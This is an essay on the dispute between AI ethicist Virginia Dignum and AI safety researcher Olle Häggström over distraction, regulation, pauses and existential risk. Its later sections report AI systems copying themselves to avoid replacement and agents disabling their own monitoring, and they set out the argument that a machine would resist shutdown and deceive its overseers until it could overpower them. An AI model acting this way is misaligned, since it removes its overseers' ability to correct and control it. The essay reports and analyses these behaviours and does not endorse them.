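Häggström cites two early attempts to find out. In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp, looked at what happened after the burst of coverage that spring. Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In his model of Google searches, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most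 of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, privacy and jobs, but at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Häggström reads these results as a substantial net gain for AI ethics, but adds that too much else changed that year to be sure of the cause.

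Friedrich ran an experiment on students as a four-week course project, described in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* (2023). His summary, *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, reports that concern about AI safety and concern about AI bias were correlated among 82 respondents (r = 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Those who answered questions about safety first reported more support for policies against bias (β = 0.23). Asking about bias first had no significant effect on concern about safety. The sample was small, so these results are only tentative evidence.

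The best evidence comes from three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

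The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

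| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

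If the headlines distracted people, the effects should be negative. The only negative effect was a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but years of such coverage could have a different effect.

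*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Häggström's fixed pool describes a research council with a set budget much better than it describes a newspaper reader. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) uses this institutional version of the argument, putting present harms first partly because researchers have limited resources. This version matters most for the WASP-HS statement, which is largely about research funding, but none of the experiments tested it.

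Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, has abandoned the distraction argument, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him admitting that he was wrong about it. Narayanan thinks the argument has failed for advocacy groups as well as for individual opinion, because the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to work together. His judgement is informed, and he used to hold the opposite view, but he did not measure the effect. Häggström (2026), in the book-chapter version of his essay, attributes the conflict mostly to misunderstandings, but the evidence on funding does not support so strong a claim.

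A reader of Friedrich's summary raised the better objection that some policies against extinction conflict with policies against present harms. People who fear a race may prefer that only a few companies build powerful systems, which would increase the concentration of power that Dignum and her co-authors worry about.

### Time for legislation

The two sides were closer than the titles of their documents suggest. Russell explained in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about* that governments move slowly, and that he wanted a pause so that "regulation can catch up". Häggström said the same in *AI*, an article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal. Alan Winfield signed the letter, and *From fear to action* cites his work on a transparency standard as an example of governance under way. Catelijne Muller, who wrote the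 reply with twelve others, appears in *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute's April 2023 recommendations to governments, where she calls the secrecy of commercial AI development worrying.

They disagreed about whether companies should keep training larger models while governments wrote the rules. Baum and colleagues wrote that regulation "may or may not slow development" and that oversight and democratic legitimacy mattered more. Häggström expected the AI Act to be out of date before it came into force, and thought it would have done nothing about OpenAI's GPT models even if the United States had been in the EU.

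The laboratories did not pause. The Future of Life Institute noted in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the EU had strengthened its draft law since March and that the US Congress had held hearings. Friedrich adds that a group of members of the European Parliament doubted the original letter's claims about existential risk but wrote their own version, which may have sped up the Act. If he is right, the call for a pause helped advance the kind of governance its critics wanted.

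### The AI Act and the calls to slow down

Dignum compares regulation to a car's brakes. People can drive fast because they know they can stop, and she argues that good rules help innovation in the same way. The comparison is a fair answer to companies that treat every rule as an obstacle. But it also supports the case for a pause, because brakes are only useful if somebody fits them before the car speeds up and they can bring it to a complete stop.

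The EU's AI Act is the main test of whether regulation works. The EU adopted it in 2024, basing it partly on guidelines from an EU expert group on which Dignum sat. The final version places special duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. The Future of Life Institute had suggested a computation threshold in 2023. Other duties apply to "high-risk" uses, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, like the mortgage system in Dignum's book.

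The duties for high-risk uses of that kind were due to start in August 2026. A few days before, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The refused applicant will therefore have waited four and a half years since *From fear to action* for these duties to apply. The delay is awkward for the premise that governance was already under way, especially because it affects the present harms that Dignum and her colleagues wanted to put first. It doesn't vindicate the pause letter either, because a six-month halt starting in March 2023 would have ended before the EU passed the Act. Dignum has no known comment on the postponement.

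Calls to slow down have grown. In late 2025 a coalition including five Nobel laureates asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Hunt took up the idea in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* during the AI summit in New Delhi and urged Britain to lead. The demand for public support gives citizens a say, which Dignum also wants.

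In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

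Most of this is governance in Dignum's sense, with a short pause built into it, so the old choice between governance and a pause no longer describes the debate well. It also suggests that the existing rules do not "far outstrip" what the 2023 letter asked for, since the head of a leading laboratory is still asking for some of the same things. There are reasons to be cautious about such offers. Anthropic called for a slowdown without explaining what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, or who would verify it, according to a commentary from the National University of Singapore. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

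Dignum is not known to have commented on these proposals, but she distrusts Anthropic. She told the Carnegie Council that, for people who have been in the field for some time, the company's part in the Vatican's document on AI "comes with alarm bells".

### Why AI is not inevitable

That interview came out on 21 July 2026, a week before the employees' letter, and Dignum spent much of it disputing the idea that nobody can stop AI. She said AI is an artefact and its makers have choices, "starting with the option of not building it". In most cases, a very small group of people makes those choices for everyone else. But people talk about AI like the weather, she said, as something they can prepare for but can't change. Politicians think this way too, so they only try to deal with the consequences.

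She thinks the story of inevitability serves that group, because people who believe it do not feel able to change anything. It also hides what the money could have paid for instead. As an example, she recalled a clip of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling investors that once the company had built a powerful AI, it would ask the AI how to earn them a return. She called the investment a "pyramid scheme" that would never pay off for everyone. Her point about choice does not depend on that forecast, because people would still have chosen to build AI even if it turned out to be enormously profitable.

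This argument is stronger than the distraction argument, but it helps supporters of a pause at least as much as it helps Dignum, because if AI is not like the weather, people can pause it too. A common objection to a pause is that nobody can stop the technology. The Future of Life Institute answered that societies have stopped technologies before, and gave human cloning as an example. In its FAQs it also cited the recombinant DNA research of the 1970s, when scientists halted some experiments and then met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules.

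A company may be unable to use the option to stop building on its own, because it could lose its place to a competitor. The institute suspected that some laboratories would have liked to pause in 2023 but felt they could not. A law that binds all of them would remove that problem within one country, and an agreement between governments might do so more widely. In the interview, Dignum described the race as a rush towards "some kind of cliff" and asked when people would benefit from "more purposeful and slow development", but she did not propose a rule for slowing it down.

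## Her case against artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Dignum doubts that anyone could build a system that escapes human control. She gives her reasons mainly in *The AI Paradox* (2026), a book for general readers whose eight chapters each deal with one paradox. The central paradox is that progress in AI makes it clearer that nothing can replace human intelligence. Kirkus Reviews found the book optimistic and reassuring. Clegg (2026), a science writer, recommended it for its ideas, but compared the prose to a government report and complained that Dignum's solutions rely on international bodies that seem incapable of much action.

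In an essay about the book, *The AI Paradox: Why the future of AI is ours to choose*, Dignum writes that she is "skeptical that superintelligent machines are the most urgent threat we face". Someone could agree and still expect superintelligence within ten years. In the book she goes further and treats the idea of superintelligence as absurd. She argues that AGI has no stable definition, that intelligence belongs to groups, and that better calculation does not produce human understanding. In a letter to *The Guardian* in January 2026, she added that computers have limits that greater scale cannot remove.

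Some of these arguments might show that no machine will ever be like a person without ruling out a machine that could overpower people. It helps to look first at what the case for danger requires.

### Häggström's argument for existential risk

Häggström sets the case out in his 2024 essay on AI ethics and AI safety. It has three premises:

1. **Capability.** People can build a machine vastly superior to a human in the mental abilities that matter for taking over the world.
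2. **Timing.** They can do it in the not-too-distant future.
3. **Goals.** Unless people make sure that its goals fit human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

He concludes that if companies keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, they risk a conflict that could end humanity.

Häggström supports the capability premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, improving a little on whatever already existed. It would be strange if that search had found the best possible brain. Engineers can imitate evolution and also study the brain. The argument depends on intelligence being a form of information processing. A critic could insist that only living things can be intelligent, but Häggström considers that very speculative. An intelligent machine would not need robots, because it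 could persuade or deceive people into acting for it.

On timing, he cites a 2020 report by Cotra, who compared trends in computing with estimates of the brain's computation and estimated a median date of about 2050. By 2024 he thought it more useful to compare current systems directly with people, and he noted that forecasts at the leading laboratories had shortened to ten years or less. He watches most closely for skill at AI research, because a system that does it well could speed up its own development.

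The goals premise rests on two ideas from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged. If it expects people to object, it also has reason to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to overcome them. Müller and Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that this confuses facts with values, since a machine could know what people think is wrong and not care.

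This third premise is the weakest. The two theses show that a capable machine could have dangerous goals, but not that training would produce them. Häggström adds that only a tiny fraction of possible values put human welfare first. But developers do not pick values at random. He accepts that the premise is unproven.

Häggström's (2025) argument does not depend on disaster being certain. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, which no sane passenger would accept. To answer him, Dignum has to show that the chance of disaster is very small. *AGI Alarmism* (2025), the abstract of a cancelled philosophy seminar at Dignum's own Umeå University, also sets a standard short of certainty. It defines AGI alarmism as the view that there is a significant chance of AGI relatively soon and that people should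 at least consider taking measures now. It lists Dignum among the view's opponents.

Dignum and Häggström debated the subject on a panel in October 2023, and Häggström wrote about it on his blog under the title *Debating AI takeover with Virginia Dignum*. In the 2024 essay he cites the debate as a typical case of AI ethicists whose counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". This is his judgement of his own opponent, and he does not repeat her arguments there. He also suggests psychological reasons why such critics dismiss the risk, including a habit of joking about the *Terminator* films. He admits that this section is his most speculative, and the critics' psychology has no bearing on whether they are right.

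### A term without a definition

Dignum's "agreement paradox" is that the more people explore AI, the harder it becomes to agree on what it is. She told the Carnegie Council that one definition usually works: "AI is what AI cannot do yet". Chess programs, spam filters and digital maps all counted as AI when they were new, then came to be seen as ordinary software. AGI is the latest example, and she complains that companies sell it as the answer to everything although it is difficult to define. In her essay, she says that AI becomes an "empty signifier" when people use the word so vaguely, and that this vagueness suits anyone who wants to avoid accountability.

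This is a fair complaint about marketing and about any law that uses the word carelessly. But it doesn't rule out a humanlike or dangerous system, because something can exist before people agree on what to call it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in September 2024 that AGI lacked a good definition but that several leading companies were pursuing it as "an entirely serious goal".

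Häggström's premises do not mention AGI. In a blog post, he argues that the concept has misled people in the opposite direction, by suggesting that a machine must acquire every part of common sense before it can be dangerous. In an often-told story, an automatic camera followed a bald linesman's head instead of the ball during a match. A system could make that sort of mistake and still be very good at breaking into computers.

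Dignum writes that governance does not need a single rigid definition, only clarity about what a rule covers. The EU's threshold for powerful models, based on the number of computing operations, provides that clarity without such a definition.

### People as a superintelligence

Dignum uses the term "superintelligence paradox" for her claim that the pursuit of AGI reveals that "true superintelligence lies in human cooperation". She reasons that human intelligence evolved on a foundation of cooperation, communication and group living, so the idea of a single machine that knows and does everything misrepresents intelligence. In the Carnegie Council interview, she started from a definition of AGI as a system more intelligent than any one of us, which two people working together already meet.

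The conclusion depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. Some people reserve the term for a machine that outperforms all of humanity put together, a standard humanity cannot meet because it cannot outperform itself. The existence of one superintelligence also doesn't prevent another, so the argument doesn't rule out a humanlike machine or a dangerous one. Machines can cooperate too, and in 1951 the computer science pioneer Alan Turing expected them to "converse with each other to sharpen their wits" (quoted in Häggström, 2023, *AI risk as a global environmental problem*).

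Dignum's argument works better as advice about what to build. In her essay, she describes climate change, inequality and the erosion of democracy as failures of governance and coordination, not of intelligence. If she is right, a superintelligent machine would not solve them. She would prefer a mix of smaller, specialised models that workers can decide how to use. This would also weaken the few companies able to train the largest models. But her examples also show that people fall far short of the cooperating whole she has in mind.

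### Aeroplanes that lay eggs

Dignum writes that "AI calculates, while humans feel". She compares the belief that AI will match or surpass human intelligence to a belief that "airplanes will soon be laying eggs" because engineers keep improving how they fly. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a review of her book in *The Nation*, Tarnoff (2026) places her in a tradition that includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. They held that the mind is nothing like a machine, so better machines come no closer to being minds.

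The comparison between aeroplanes and birds supports, at most, the view that machines will not become humanlike. An aeroplane cannot lay eggs, but it flies faster than any bird and can drop bombs. Likewise, people who fear an AI takeover are worried about what machines could do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence as what a system can do, and cites a definition of it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A machine could have a great deal of this ability and feel nothing. In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), Dignum says that AI can replace tasks but "cannot replace being human". That does not rule out dangerous AI, because tasks include harmful ones such as shutting down a power grid.

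She also makes claims that, if true, would affect how dangerous AI could be. According to Tarnoff, she says AI struggles with complex reasoning and with reasoning about how concepts relate. She writes that large language models "merely simulate patterns extracted from their training data". Her 2025 slides, *AI: Responsibility in a Changing World*, describe AI as unable to distinguish the possible from the impossible. Systems with these defects would be unable to carry out plans that required something new.

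### The evidence of late 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because nobody can copy a proof that does not exist yet. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November the company released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). According to the conjecture, a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof shows that sometimes no such path exists, so the models can tell the possible from the impossible in at least one demanding field.

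None of this shows that the models understand mathematics as a person does. Tarnoff points out that researchers disagree even about what "comprehension" means for such systems. But if simulating patterns can settle questions that mathematicians couldn't answer for decades, we can no longer infer what the systems can't do from the fact that they simulate patterns.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this figure had reached up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to almost seven working weeks. The trend may not last, and the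 tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers. But they also resemble parts of AI research, so the result supports Häggström's premise about timing.

*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) gives Dignum some support. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

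We would not expect a person who can prove a famous conjecture to stumble over questions like these. The result fits Dignum's view that machine ability is different from human ability, not an earlier stage of it. It also affects how dangerous these systems are, because taking control of anything important would take many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, would complete a 50-step plan only about 36% of the time. But agents can check their work and try again. Unreliability is a reason to think current systems are less dangerous than their best results suggest, but their successors could still be dangerous.

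### The limits of computers

In her letter to *The Guardian*, Dignum argued that AI systems, like all computers, are Turing machines, and that learning and scale do not remove the limits of such machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time, following fixed rules. Turing's 1936 work implies that no such machine can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

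Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P, uses H to check whether P would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs that it won't, and runs forever if H outputs that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

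More hardware will not remove this limit. But the limit rules out a method that works for every possible program, and people have no such method either. A machine could have this limit and still plan better than any person. To rule out even a humanlike machine, Dignum would also need the premise that human thought does something no computer can do, which nobody has shown. Turing knew these limits, and in the 1951 passage he still expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long.

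If anything, the limit is a problem for the people in charge. Suppose an inspector had a program that could tell whether any other program would ever switch off its own monitor. The inspector could take a program that never touches its monitor and add a final instruction to switch it off. The modified program would reach that instruction only if the original program stops, so the inspector could tell whether any program ever stops, which no program can determine in every case. People can still verify particular programs, or design them to be easy to verify, but no test of good behaviour works for all programs. This is a good reason to prefer, as Dignum does, watching what a system does from outside.

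### Self-preservation without consciousness

She wrote her letter in response to Yoshua Bengio, who had warned in the same newspaper about AI systems resisting shutdown. Futurism's *Drive to Survive*, an article about his remarks, describes a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models. In the test, OpenAI's models copied themselves to another drive to try to avoid being replaced by a more obedient model. According to the article, the models were probably following patterns in their training data, and their behaviour should not be compared to an animal's drive to survive.

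Dignum distinguished designed self-maintenance from conscious self-preservation. A laptop's low-battery warning helps keep the machine running, but the laptop does not want to live. She thought confusing the two would mislead the public and policymakers.

The problem is that some behaviour is neither designed nor conscious. An engineer deliberately added the battery warning, but a model could copy itself to another drive without being conscious or designed to do so. Instrumental convergence offers an explanation. An agent cannot finish its task after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

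P. A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, replied to Dignum in *The Guardian* that the governance problem is the same whether or not an AI's self-preservation is conscious. Lopez is right as far as safety is concerned. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, and engineers have to deal with such behaviour whether or not the agents feel anything.

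Bengio and Dignum agree more than their exchange suggests. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* explains that Bengio and Eric Elmoznino worry people might be so impressed by the appearance of consciousness that they give AI systems the self-preservation of living things. Dignum similarly fears that people will mistake a machine for a person.

Dignum and Bengio differ more on whether a machine could be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* that in 2023 Bengio and other researchers found "no obvious technological barriers" to it, according to a wide range of mainstream theories. That same year David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, estimated the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. Dignum objected in her letter that nobody has explained how experience could arise from manipulating symbols. That is true, but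 nobody has explained how it arises from nerve cells either. Neither she nor Bengio needs to resolve the question of consciousness to decide whether people should be able to switch a system off.

### Making something and controlling it

In the book, Dignum writes that because people build AI, "we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices". Tarnoff agrees that people build AI, but denies that they will therefore always understand and control it. A mechanic can open up a car and see how it works, but the developers of a large language model cannot say precisely why it gave a particular answer, even though they know how it learns to predict the next word.

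Dignum calls language models "a cognitive Frankenstein's monster", stitched together from fragments of human language and lacking real understanding. Tarnoff objects that the monster in Mary Shelley's novel thinks, feels and schemes, teaches himself to read, and kills members of his maker's family. He wants to restrict AI to certain parts of life because he thinks people cannot fully predict it or make it obey, though he does not worry about it killing everyone.

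Tarnoff's objection shows a problem with Dignum's sentence, which treats control and responsibility as if they went together. If a dog slips its lead, its owner no longer controls it but is still responsible for what it does. So Dignum's argument that people are responsible for what they make could hold even if Tarnoff is right.

She did not mention his review when she spoke to the Carnegie Council three months later, but two of her remarks bear on it. She said that people can choose not to build a system at all. This gives them real control, but only until the system exists and others have copies. She also said that AI built on rules, plans and causes is more transparent and easier to regulate than AI built from data. Companies could recover some control by choosing such designs, but they have put most of their money into AI built from data.

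Dignum's early work offers a better answer. In OperA, her framework for organising software agents, institutions have to maintain control over an agent, and making the agent does not guarantee that control. But Häggström expects a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals to deceive those institutions until it can overpower them.
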